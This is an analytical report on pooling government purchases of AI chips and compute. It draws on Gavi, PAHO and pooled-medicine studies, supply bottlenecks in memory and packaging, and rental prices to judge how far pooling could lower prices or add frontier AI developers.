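# Pooled buying of AI chips and the number of frontier AI developers

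## Pooled buying and the market for AI chips

In pooled procurement, several buyers combine their orders, or at least negotiate with suppliers together. Countries have bought vaccines and medicines this way for years. Some governments and researchers now propose doing the same for accelerators, or for AI computing capacity in general, known as compute. Accelerators are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In November 2026, participants at a UN-backed summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, proposed shared regional pools of GPUs to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The European Union and India each already buy compute jointly in some form.

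Most advocates of pooled buying start with fairness, pointing to a large gap in computing capacity. According to June 2025 figures in the World Bank's *Compute*, middle-income countries other than China and India produce 15% of world output but hold 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers. Supercomputers are a rough proxy for AI chips, but few countries publish figures on the chips themselves.

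It is less clear how a pool would use its chips. It might only give more hospitals, ministries and small firms access to existing AI models. Or it might increase the number of frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or close to the highest capability reached so far. Only a handful exist today. More of them could reduce a few companies' control over a powerful technology, but could also speed up the race between developers, put dangerous capabilities in more hands and give regulators more laboratories to watch.

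### Ways to pool an order

Suppose ten countries each want 2,000 accelerators. In the loosest arrangement, they tell each other what prices and delivery dates they got, but buy separately. This costs almost nothing and helps a ministry that has never bought a chip recognise a bad quote, but the supplier still has ten small customers.

Under joint negotiation with separate contracts, one team negotiates the price and terms for all ten countries. Each country then signs its own contract and pays its own bill. The supplier risks losing an order for 20,000 chips if the talks fail. However, members may leave halfway through if they get a better private offer, and the supplier has a strong incentive to make one.

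A central buyer closes that gap. One agency collects the money, signs a single contract for 20,000 chips and shares them out. It has more bargaining power, but it also has to choose one specification for ten countries with different needs and decide who waits if only 12,000 chips arrive. Both jobs are awkward, and looser arrangements leave them to each country.

Buyers who make an advance purchase commitment bind themselves, before the product or the factory exists, to buy a stated amount on stated terms. They can add such a commitment to either kind of joint deal. The supplier can borrow against it to build capacity that would otherwise have looked too risky. The buyers bear the risk that the goods arrive late or that a better product comes out in the meantime. A single large company can make an advance purchase commitment without a pool, and in the chip industry the largest companies do.

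A pool must also decide whether to buy chips and run them in its own data centres or to buy compute access time, which is hours of use of someone else's accelerators. According to the World Bank, buyers of chips get exclusive access to new hardware and control over it, but they face heavy capital costs, complicated operations and frequent replacement. Renters pay little up front and can expand quickly, but renting gets expensive at very large scale over long periods, and moving to another provider can be hard. The World Bank treats renting as the main option for nearly everyone outside the leading AI companies. A pool that rents bargains with Amazon or Microsoft rather than with Nvidia.

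### A Gavi for compute

The fullest version of the proposal comes from ITS Rio, a Brazilian research institute on technology and society. The proposed alliance is modelled on Gavi, which has helped poorer countries buy vaccines since 2000. ITS Rio's draft, *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, dates from around the end of 2024, since it cites a UN report from September 2024 and suggests launching the alliance at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The institute's director, Fabro Steibel, was still arguing for the alliance in June 2025, at the panel recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025).

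ITS Rio describes three obstacles to buying vaccines in the 1990s. Many countries could not get good prices on their own, there were few manufacturers and not enough doses, and some governments lacked the staff to run a purchase competently. Each obstacle has a counterpart in AI chips, and the institute borrows Gavi's remedies with little change.

Gavi's central method is to pool demand from many countries, which gives manufacturers a larger and more predictable market. ITS Rio credits this with lower prices, a steadier supply and the entry of new manufacturers. Gavi also asks the countries it supports to pay part of the cost, and their share rises as their economies grow until they pay all of it. Under the compute version, members would likewise pay more as their economies and AI capacity grew.

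The third borrowed idea comes from the International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), which turns promises of future aid into money that Gavi can spend now. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges that run for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, as treasury manager, issues bonds against those pledges, and Gavi gets the proceeds at once. The donors' payments over the years then repay the bondholders. ITS Rio wants similar "compute bonds" backed by companies as well as governments.

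The bonds look like the weakest part of the analogy. It is reasonable for donors to spend 15 years paying for a vaccine because the child keeps the immunity, but chips age much faster. Jackson and Hogg (2025) note in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background paper for the OECD, that new generations of accelerators appear every one or two years and can quickly make the old ones redundant. A donor on a 15-year schedule would spend most of it paying for obsolete chips. Long bonds make better sense for the buildings, power supply and cooling, which outlast several generations of chips.

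Steibel described a division of labour for the alliance, also taken from Gavi. One group would raise the money and account for it, another would settle the technical question of what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it out. He asked whether compute is the same as vaccines and answered, "Some yes, some no." He wanted Brazil, which by the figures he cited has 0.2% of the world's computing power, to have access to compute, but he did not insist that it own the machines.

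ITS Rio would include technology companies in the alliance's governance, much as the pharmaceutical industry's federation had a seat in the working group that set up Gavi. This may bring expertise and donations. But an alliance whose main purpose is to bargain with a few suppliers loses bargaining power if board seats let those suppliers see its budget and fallback plans.

### The fund the UN has in mind

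ITS Rio presents its alliance as in line with a second proposal, the Global Fund for AI, which the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide". Among other things, the fund would give developers from low-income countries shared computing to train models on. Member states did not create the fund. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted the same month, they asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI capacity that took the advisory body's idea into account (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*).

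António Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He suggested a starting commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, mostly from governments and philanthropies. He also cited Gavi's bonds as a model for "AI development bonds".

The report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity. Tier 0 countries have weak connectivity, unreliable power and hardly any expertise, while tier 4 countries train their own large models. The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. A tier 1 country has some basic computing in a university or ministry and a few pilot projects in areas such as health or farming. Guterres thought the most workable start for countries at this stage was a minimal amount of local computing plus cloud services. The fund is not for tier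 4 countries, which he said often finance their growth with private equity and debt.

The two proposals have different aims, although ITS Rio groups them together. ITS Rio complains that companies in the Global South cannot afford to train models, citing a price of $70 million for a three-month training run. The fund Guterres describes would mostly help countries use and adapt models that others have trained.

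Another difference is that Gavi pools orders, while the UN fund would pool only money. If the fund gave that money as grants to 40 governments and each bought chips separately, suppliers would still face 40 small customers, and the fund would have no more bargaining power than its largest grantee. To get the effect that ITS Rio attributes to Gavi, the fund would have to pool orders too, but Guterres's report does not propose buying chips jointly. Its closest proposal is a scheme to match donated computing credits with countries that can use them.

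Progress since then has been slow. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres named a target of $3 billion, which he described as under 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. Larger sums have been announced, including a $60 billion AI fund that an African summit resolved to set up in early 2025, but Guterres warned that several such announcements did not identify where the money would come from.

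In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) questions whether poorer countries should spend money on AI chips at all. He notes that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy badly. He recommends improving governance and the conditions for businesses to use existing AI. A pool that bought access time for ordinary users might still be justified, though one that set out to build training clusters would be harder to defend.

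### Who designs, makes and owns the chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that a pool would want. Jackson and Hogg cite an estimate that it has over 80% of the market for GPUs used in AI. Its nearest rival in GPUs, AMD, started late and has struggled to catch up, partly because so much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming environment for its own hardware. This dependence weakens any threat by a pool to switch suppliers, because its members would also have to adapt their software.

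Google and Amazon also design accelerators, but mainly for their own data centres. Others have typically been able to rent these chips through the owner's cloud service but not buy them. That is starting to change. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. In China, Huawei had an estimated 28% of the accelerator market in 2025, compared with Nvidia's 54%, and US export restrictions are separating the Chinese market from the rest of the world's.

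Neither Nvidia nor AMD manufactures its own chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips on contract, and its management said in 2024 that 99% of AI accelerators used its technology. TSMC depends on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A buyers' pool would therefore face concentrated suppliers at almost every level of the supply chain, including levels where it would not buy directly.

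Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the companies with the largest cloud data centres) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI adds up different chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. The 71% is approximate because peak performance is an imperfect measure of how chips perform on real tasks, and the data miss some owners and exclude chips smuggled into China. The upward trend is probably more reliable than the 71% figure.

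Developers can also use chips without owning them. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of the compute behind their models from cloud companies. A new developer could in principle do the same, without a pool buying chips for it. But it would need a cloud company willing to set the capacity aside, and the largest cloud companies also need capacity for their own AI laboratories.

More recent sales figures suggest that buyers other than the hyperscalers can get chips, and in growing numbers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about double the figure of a year earlier, at a gross margin of nearly 75%. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion. Hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion, or 56% of the data-centre total, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The remaining $47.5 billion came from specialised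 AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, and sales to that group had almost tripled in a year. These buyers tend to have a great deal of money, though. The $3 billion that Guterres hopes to raise equals about two and a half days of Nvidia's data-centre sales at that quarter's pace.

### The scarcest input

Current AI chips have three main components. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and feed it data. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins the two in one unit with much denser connections than ordinary packaging allows. A shortage of any one of the three limits how many finished chips the industry can ship.

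Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. The companies do not publish these quantities, so the estimate rests on many assumptions about prices, yields and delays, but the difference is too large to result from errors in those assumptions.

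The difference between 12% and 90% affects how easily an AI company can get more chips. Makers of phones and PCs buy most of the advanced logic, so an AI company that needs more can outbid them and get it fairly soon. AI chip designers already buy nearly all the HBM and packaging, so a higher bid by one of them mostly takes supply from another, and the total rises only when somebody builds more production lines.

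The main constraint on AI chip production has shifted from packaging to memory. Packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), but TSMC then expanded its capacity. Epoch AI reports that the four designers' share of CoWoS fell to roughly 80–85%, while they took nearly all the HBM made in the second half of 2025. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM, and all three had effectively sold out as of May 2026. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

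Component costs also suggest that the main constraint has shifted from packaging to memory. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. In *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, the newsletter techsoda also identified memory as the binding constraint in mid-2026. It cited a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that TSMC's shortfall in CoWoS packaging would shrink from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by its end.

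Logic chips may be the next to run short. Epoch AI expects advanced factory capacity to tighten as new accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin move to a finer manufacturing process, where AI will use a larger share of the capacity. The Vera Rubin systems have now shipped and brought in $20 billion in their first quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Capacity has probably begun to tighten, but memory is still more likely to be the scarcest input in late 2026.

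Until memory makers expand production, most of the finished chips a pool buys would otherwise have gone to other customers. To increase the total supply, the pool would have to give those makers a commitment large enough to justify new HBM lines. Nvidia is already well ahead in making such commitments. Its commitments to its suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, an increase 37 times the target for the UN fund.

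### From a joint order to a new developer

A joint order could change the number of frontier developers only through several steps, some of which can fail while others hold. The obvious one is a lower price. A supplier gives a discount to keep an order it doesn't want to lose, so the pool's leverage depends on how much the supplier would earn by selling the same chips to others. Hyperscalers spend $60 billion a quarter at Nvidia, so it appears to have a very good alternative to selling to the pool.

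Even without a discount, large and dependable orders might bring new firms into chip design or memory, as ITS Rio believes Gavi's orders did for vaccines. That would take years and a great deal of capital. In the meantime, a pool might get its members chips earlier than they would get them alone, which could be worth more than a 10% discount to a country at the back of the queue.

If the chips arrive and members use them to run existing models, AI will be more widely used, but there will be no new frontier developer. A new one will appear only if someone concentrates enough of the chips on training, and only if they had lacked compute rather than researchers, data or the money for the next, larger run. Whether a new developer would make the world safer depends on how existing developers respond to another rival, how well the newcomer guards its models against theft and misuse, and whether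 regulators and evaluators have the staff, access and legal powers to check one more laboratory.

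## How pooling orders changes the price

A pool may pay less because it has more bargaining power, because suppliers compete for its one large contract, because it costs less to sell to, or because its orders are more predictable. Health agencies have relied on all four advantages when buying medicines together. In the two most careful studies, the average saving from a pool that worked was mostly between 13% and 30%. AI chips differ from medicines in ways that probably make the saving much smaller, at least while chips are scarce.

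### Where a discount comes from

A supplier will not accept less than other customers would pay, and a buyer will not pay more than the goods are worth to it. The price settles between these limits. Pooling orders lowers the price if losing the pool's order would hurt the supplier more, per unit, than losing a small customer's order would.

A larger buyer does not always gain this way. *Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020) reviews several economic models in which the result depends on how the supplier's costs change with volume. Suppose a factory has ten equal customers. Goods for the first cost it $1 a unit, goods for the second $2, and so on up to $10 for the tenth. If the factory lost any one customer, it would stop making its most expensive units, so a customer who bargains alone is bargaining over units that cost $10. If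 the goods are worth $20 a unit to each customer and the two sides split the difference, that customer pays $15 a unit. A pool of all ten bargains over the whole output, which costs $5.50 a unit on average, so it pays $12.75.

If the costs are reversed, so that the first customer's goods cost $10 a unit and the tenth's cost $1, the lone customer pays $10.50. The pool still pays $12.75, so pooling raises the price by about a fifth. Chip makers look more like the first factory, at least in the short run. While memory and packaging limit output, every extra chip for one customer must come from another, and the more chips a supplier diverts, the more valuable the orders it has to turn down.

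Size can also weaken a buyer's bargaining position. In a 2019 model by Inderst and Montez, the bigger the buyer, the harder it is for the buyer and supplier to replace each other. A ministry that fails to agree with Nvidia on 2,000 chips might find them elsewhere within a few months, but a pool that needs 20,000 would have more trouble.

Dubois and colleagues' own model is more favorable to pooling because it assumes that small buyers do not bargain. A pharmacy or hospital accepts the listed price or goes without, while a central agency negotiates. Under that assumption, pooling always lowers prices, whatever the supplier's costs. It also lowers the prices of rival products outside the deal, because their makers have to respond. The assumption is reasonable for a rural hospital but less so for a government with $80 million to spend on accelerators, though a government that has never bought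 any may in practice accept the first quote.

A single large contract can also make suppliers compete harder, because the loser sells nothing. This only works if at least two suppliers can fill the order and the buyers would accept either. Chip purchases poorly meet this condition because Nvidia has such a large share of the market and so much software depends on its chips. Renting chips meets it better. In November 2026, Nvidia's newest systems were shipping at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer. A pool could ask all five to bid for the same hours on the same hardware, and its members could switch between them without rewriting any software. India has already bought access time through tenders.

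Selling to a pool may also be cheaper, since the supplier negotiates one contract and collects one payment. For chips, though, this could justify only a small discount, even if the supplier passed on all its savings. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include all its research as well as its selling costs, were $9.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or 8% of its revenue. A pool can also make selling more expensive. Dubois and colleagues cite a study of joint purchasing in Brazil, by Barbosa and Fiuza, which found that adding buyers with poor credit may raise the price for the whole group. A pool of heavily indebted governments would have this problem unless a development bank guaranteed payment.

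Firm orders placed well in advance let a manufacturer plan production and avoid unsold stock. Nvidia doesn't need much help with this while orders exceed output, but its huge commitments to its own suppliers would put it at risk of large losses if demand fell. A promise to keep buying in a slump would therefore be valuable to Nvidia if it came from a large pool.

### Forty medicines in seven countries

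*A systematic review of pooled procurement of medicines and vaccines* identified 29 empirical studies of how pooling affected prices or costs. Most reported lower prices, although these did not always last. Some reductions were very large. Medicine prices fell by 30% to 46% in Beijing, Hebei and Shandong after provincial pooling, and hepatitis C medicines in Colombia became 90% cheaper once the country bought them through an international fund.

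Such comparisons can easily exaggerate the effect of pooling. Medicine prices often fall anyway as more manufacturers enter, and governments tend to pool purchases they expect to save money on. A study of Colombia attributed part of the price drop there to better planning and new laws.

Dubois and colleagues tried harder than most to remove these distortions. They had sales records for forty medicines, most of them available as generics, from the Philippines, Senegal, Serbia, Tunisia, Zambia, three South African provinces and the Indian state of Kerala. Most of the records cover 2015 to 2017. In the Philippines, Serbia and South Africa, public authorities bought some medicines through a central agency and others locally, while private buyers bought separately. They could therefore compare prices across these channels for the same medicine in the same country and year.

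In the Philippines, the central agency paid a raw average of $0.11 per tablet or equivalent dose for a set of common medicines, compared with $0.46 for local public buyers and $0.77 for private buyers. Much of the gap may come from differences in what they bought. The central agency bought only eight of the medicines in the study, from four manufacturers, while local public buyers bought 21, from 163 manufacturers.

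Dubois and colleagues found that central purchase was roughly 40% cheaper than private purchase for the same medicine in the same country and year. The saving fell to about 33% when they compared only identical products from the same manufacturer, and to 15% when they then corrected for how governments choose which medicines to buy centrally. Local public purchases were not significantly cheaper than private ones, so the saving seems to come from centralisation and not from having a public buyer.

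Even the 15% may not be an effect of pooling. The period was too short for the economists to follow the same medicine as it moved from local to central purchasing, which would have been a better test. The fall from 40% to 15% is also a good reason to distrust simpler studies that report huge savings.

The saving also depended on how many suppliers there were. Dubois and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares. The index is 100% for a single supplier and 50% for two equal suppliers. The saving from central purchase shrank as the index rose and vanished at 46%, close to the level for two equal suppliers.

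Nvidia has over 80% of the AI GPU market, which would put the index for that market above 64%. Taken literally, the result means a pool buying GPUs should expect no discount. However, the 46% threshold is not very certain, because without the correction for governments' choices, the saving did not vanish until the index reached 87%. The GPU market could easily lie between the two figures. More importantly, the study covers only pooling within a country, whereas most proposals for AI chips would pool orders between countries.

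### Pools that cross borders

Wang and Zahur (2024), in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, compared both kinds of pooling. Their data come from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which pays for medicines in poorer countries and requires recipients to report what they bought and the price. They analysed 39,289 purchases of HIV, malaria and tuberculosis medicines and other antibiotics in 106 countries between 2007 and 2017.

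A country could buy directly from a manufacturer or through an intermediary. The Global Fund has run an international pool since 2009. The pool negotiates long-term agreements on prices and volumes, and its purchasing agents charge a fee of 1.5% to 5%. UN agencies, mainly UNICEF, also combine orders from many countries. Twelve countries in the data had a central medical store, which pools orders within the country.

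Wang and Zahur found that the Global Fund's pool was 20% cheaper than direct purchase and the UN agencies were 13% cheaper when each transaction was counted once. The savings were 30% and 23% when each combination of medicine, country and year was counted once. The first method gives more weight to large countries, which gain less from international pooling. UMass Amherst's *Pooled Buying Can Reduce Costs of Life-Saving Drugs, But Planning is Key*, a summary of the version of their paper in the *Journal of Health Economics*, gives the lower range of 13% to 20%. Central medical stores brought no consistent saving on average.

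Countries may join a pool at times when prices are changing for other reasons, such as an epidemic. To account for this, Wang and Zahur predicted how a country would buy each medicine based on how it bought its other medicines that year. A malaria outbreak may change how a ministry buys malaria drugs, but it should not immediately change how it buys HIV drugs. This lowered the estimated savings from 30% and 23% to 21% and 16%, which is still substantial.

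Their data also help separate the effect of bargaining weight from that of order size, which Dubois and colleagues could not do. Doubling an order lowered the price by only about 2%, and orders placed through the pools were barely larger than direct ones. Half of all orders were worth less than $12,600. The pools evidently saved money by negotiating the price of many small orders together. Governments could in principle do the same for AI chips, even if they buy at different times.

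Countries that bought relatively little of a medicine saved 43% through the Global Fund's pool, compared with 22% for larger buyers. Wang and Zahur think that small buyers gain most because they are least able to negotiate on their own, which is encouraging for the countries that would join a compute pool. The results by age of medicine are less encouraging, because a chip pool would mostly buy new products. The Global Fund's pool saved 36% on medicines approved before 1990 but only 15% on those approved since 1997. Wang and Zahur suggest that the older medicines had fewer manufacturers, so the difference may reflect concentration among sellers.

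Countries also waited about 114 days longer after ordering through the Global Fund's pool than after ordering directly, although pooled orders were more likely to arrive on the promised date. They had to order early so that the pool could reach the volumes at which its agreements lowered the price. A medicine is just as useful four months later if the ministry has planned for the delay, but AI chips go out of date much faster, so the same delay would use up a good part of the time when a chip is most useful.

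### Does concentration help or hurt a pool?

At first sight the two studies disagree. Dubois and colleagues found that pooling saved less where there were few suppliers, while Wang and Zahur found that international pools saved more there. Wang and Zahur's results by type of pool largely remove the conflict. They split their data at the median level of supplier concentration:

| How the country bought | Saving in more concentrated markets | Saving in less concentrated markets |
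|---|---|---|
| Global Fund's international pool | 37% | 20% |
| UN agencies | 29% | 15% |
| National central medical store | No clear saving | 15% |

The national stores follow the pattern that Dubois and colleagues found. The international pools follow the opposite pattern, but their study did not include any. The evidence on the national stores is thin, because it comes from a dozen countries and the estimate for concentrated markets is too imprecise to rule out a moderate saving.

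The difference probably arises because the two kinds of pool get their discounts in different ways. A national store mainly makes manufacturers compete for its contract, which helps little when only one or two can supply the medicine. Its order is also usually a small part of a global manufacturer's sales. An international pool can be a large enough customer that even a dominant manufacturer fears losing it. Its members would probably also pay the highest markups in concentrated markets if they bought alone, so the pool has more room to bargain the price down.

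This explanation is plausible, but Wang and Zahur offer it as an interpretation and did not test it directly. Their "more concentrated" half includes every market above the median, many of which may have had several manufacturers, so it is weak evidence about bargaining with a firm as dominant as Nvidia.

A compute pool would resemble the favourable case in having small buyers and a concentrated market, but it would lack the large share of demand. The Global Fund paid for about 40% of poorer countries' spending on HIV medicines, and its pool handled about 40% of the Fund-financed spending in Wang and Zahur's data. If that average held for HIV medicines, the pool bought around a sixth of the HIV medicines those countries bought. Nvidia also has much richer customers who already buy most of its output, whereas the mostly generic manufacturers of HIV medicines had no such customers waiting to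 buy the same pills.

### The lowest-price clause

Buyers can demand the lowest price a seller gives any customer instead of bargaining over each purchase. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) has done this for vaccines. Since 1979, its Revolving Fund has combined the vaccine needs of countries in the Americas into joint tenders. Members all pay the same published price, whatever their national income. *Assessing perceptions of establishing a vaccine pooled procurement mechanism* credits the fund with lower prices and fewer shortages, and notes that a published price helps governments budget.

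According to *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination Programs in the Americas*, 32 of the 41 countries and territories with flu vaccination programmes get their vaccines through the fund, more than 30 million doses a year. The exceptions include the United States, Canada, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina, which make their own flu vaccines or buy directly from manufacturers. This fits Wang and Zahur's finding that large buyers have less to gain from an international pool.

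The fund's contracts require suppliers to give PAHO their lowest available price, as *A win-win solution?* explains. Manufacturers of newer vaccines prefer tiered pricing, in which richer countries pay more. Most of PAHO's members are middle-income countries, so under tiered pricing they would normally pay more than the poorest countries, but the contracts forbid this.

Gavi, the vaccine alliance that inspired ITS Rio's compute proposal, started from the opposite principle, that the "poorest country segment should have the lowest effective price", according to *Charting the evolution of approaches employed by the Global Alliance for Vaccines*. In 2000, UNICEF, which buys Gavi's vaccines, asked manufacturers for large discounts for the poorest countries. In return, it promised not to use the discounted prices as a reference when buying for anyone else.

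The two principles conflicted in 2010 over vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. PAHO had negotiated a price of $21.75 a dose for Wyeth's vaccine in 2008–09. GSK then agreed to supply a newer vaccine for up to 72 developing countries through an advance purchase commitment run by Gavi. If PAHO could claim Gavi's price too, every dollar the manufacturer took off the price for the poorest countries would also come off each dose it sold to Latin America. If it sold the same number of doses to both groups, the clause would double the cost of any discount, so the manufacturer might offer a smaller one or none.

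In 2015 the newer pneumococcal vaccines cost an average of $4.18 a dose in low-income countries supported by Gavi and $51.60 in high-income countries, according to *Procurement of Category 2 Vaccines in China*. PAHO's earlier price was therefore less than half of what high-income countries later paid, but about five times what Gavi-supported countries paid. These ratios are rough because the vaccines and years differ.

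PAHO has a reasonable case, because its members include small countries that would have little bargaining power on their own, and average income is a poor guide to what a health ministry can afford. But the clause protects middle-income buyers by making discounts for the poorest more expensive to offer. This does serious harm, and that harm does not fall on the members who benefit from the clause.

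A compute pool might find such a clause easier to get than an outright discount. Nvidia would give up little by extending its best price to a customer that accounts for less than 1% of its sales, so the clause would hardly discourage it from giving Microsoft a discount. But the clause would be difficult to enforce because large chip orders, unlike doses of vaccine, can differ considerably between buyers. An order may include networking equipment, support and a delivery date, so the supplier could nearly always argue that the other customer's deal was not comparable.

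Tiered chip prices encourage resale. If Nvidia sold accelerators to poor countries at half price, some would soon be resold elsewhere, just as smuggled chips already reach China. Cloud access is easier to control, because the cloud company keeps the chips and can check who is using them. Countries that want a discount because they are poor should probably ask for it on cloud access.

### A worked example for chips

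The following example uses illustrative figures to show the effect of scarcity. Suppose an accelerator is worth $40,000 to a buyer, and the price always settles midway between that value and the supplier's floor, the lowest price it would accept.

If the supplier has spare capacity, its floor is the cost of making one more chip, say $10,000, and the price is $25,000. If the supplier is sold out and other customers are paying $38,000, its floor rises to $38,000 and the price to $39,000. The $10,000 production cost then no longer affects the price.

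Now suppose a pool wants 20% of the supplier's output. If the talks fail, the supplier has to find other customers for all those chips at once, which pushes the resale price down by 10%, to $34,200. The pool therefore pays $37,100 a chip, which is $1,900, or about 5%, less than a small buyer pays.

The pool may get an even lower price, because the lower resale price could also reduce what the supplier earns on its other sales. For each chip that the pool refuses, the supplier has four others to sell, and it might lose $3,800 on each of those. That would lower its floor by another $15,200, to $19,000, and the price to $29,500. This is the extreme case. Only part of the other sales would be affected, because customers who had already signed at a fixed price would keep paying it.

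| Situation | Supplier's floor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Sold out, small buyer | $38,000 | $39,000 |
| Sold out, pool takes 20% of output | $34,200 | $37,100 |
| Same pool, a quarter of other sales also fall in price | $30,400 | $35,200 |
| Same pool, all other sales also fall in price | $19,000 | $29,500 |

Scarcity also makes negotiating skill less valuable. In the sold-out market, a perfect negotiator for a small buyer could only bring the price down from $39,000 to $38,000. With spare capacity, the same negotiator could bring it down from $25,000 to $10,000.

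The pool saves money only if its members are willing to go without chips should talks with the supplier fail, and members of real pools may not be. If Kenya and Peru place their own orders the next day, the demand comes back and the resale price hardly moves. A supplier that expects this has no reason to give the pool a discount.

The pool must also be large. At the latest quarter's pace, 20% of Nvidia's data-centre sales would be about $86 billion a year, far more than the UN fund could spend. If other customers are already waiting to buy at $38,000, they would take the chips that a much smaller pool refused, and the price would stay at $39,000.

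A pool of rich countries could get much closer to 20%, but it would include governments and companies that already bargain for themselves. The evidence on such buyers is less impressive. Dubois and colleagues cite a study of French bottled water in which alliances between retailers, which also bargain for themselves, reduced retail prices by roughly 7%.

### High margins and rising rents

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sold, was 74.8% in the latest quarter, up from 73.4% a year earlier. It therefore spent about $25 on production for every $100 of sales, close to the ratio in the sold-out example. A negotiator might reasonably conclude that Nvidia could cut its prices by 20% and still make a large profit.

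A supplier whose price is far above its production cost could give the pool a discount, but it has no reason to while another customer will pay the full price. A sold-out supplier compares the pool's offer with other customers' offers rather than with its production cost. In the example, a chip that costs $10,000 to make still sells for $39,000. The high gross margin is partly a result of the same scarcity that leaves the pool with little leverage.

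A high margin helps a pool get a discount when the seller can easily make more of the product. Wang and Zahur found that the Global Fund's pool saved about 25% even on medicines that had been under patent in the buyer's country. A drug company can usually make another batch at low cost, so an extra sale at a reduced price still adds to its profit. Nvidia cannot easily make more chips while its suppliers are short of memory, so a discounted sale to the pool would replace a sale at full price.

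Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer. This does not necessarily mean that its customers are getting better deals, since more expensive components would also lower the margin.

Rental prices are a better sign of bargaining room because they respond quickly to shortages. They rose for most of 2026. In November the spot price of renting an Nvidia B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, was 28% higher than in May, according to figures from the data company Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Rental prices for older chips such as the H100 rose less. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, notes that the price of AI tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for their models, fell while chip rental prices rose.

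List prices went up too. TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly price from October, from $3.85 to $4.50 for an H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for a B200. A pool that had negotiated 10% off the new B200 price would have paid $7.65, still more than the September list price.

By late November, the shortage showed signs of easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in recent weeks. Brokers told the same outlet that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, reportedly cut its hourly price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*).

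These reports are compatible with the 28% rise, since prices can climb for five months and then slip. It is too early to say the shortage is over. SpaceX's reduced price was still above what Nebius charged for a B200, so SpaceX may have been asking too much. But if cloud companies do have idle servers, the lowest price they will accept falls towards the cost of running them, and even a small pool that rents could get a real discount.

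A pool would then have to decide how long to commit for. Between May and November, the price of a 12-month B200 contract rose by 22% and that of a 24-month contract by 14%, half as much as the spot price. A long contract would suit ministries and universities with steady needs, and it would give the cloud company predictable income, for which suppliers sometimes accept a lower price. But if rents keep falling, a pool that signs for two years now could pay more than its members would have paid by waiting and renting on their own.

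## Whether pooled demand brings in new suppliers

A pool's discount helps only its members, and only until the contract ends. A new manufacturer would be worth more, because it would add to supply and push its rivals to cut prices for everyone. ITS Rio credits Gavi's pooled orders with bringing new manufacturers into the vaccine market, and hopes pooled orders for chips will do the same.

The vaccine record partly supports the idea that pooled demand expands supply. Large, predictable orders persuaded existing companies to build more capacity. Newcomers also entered the market, but several had grants as well as orders, and the best-documented one took more than a decade to enter. Chips pose a further problem because most chip designers depend on the same few factories.

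### Why a firm order can get a factory built

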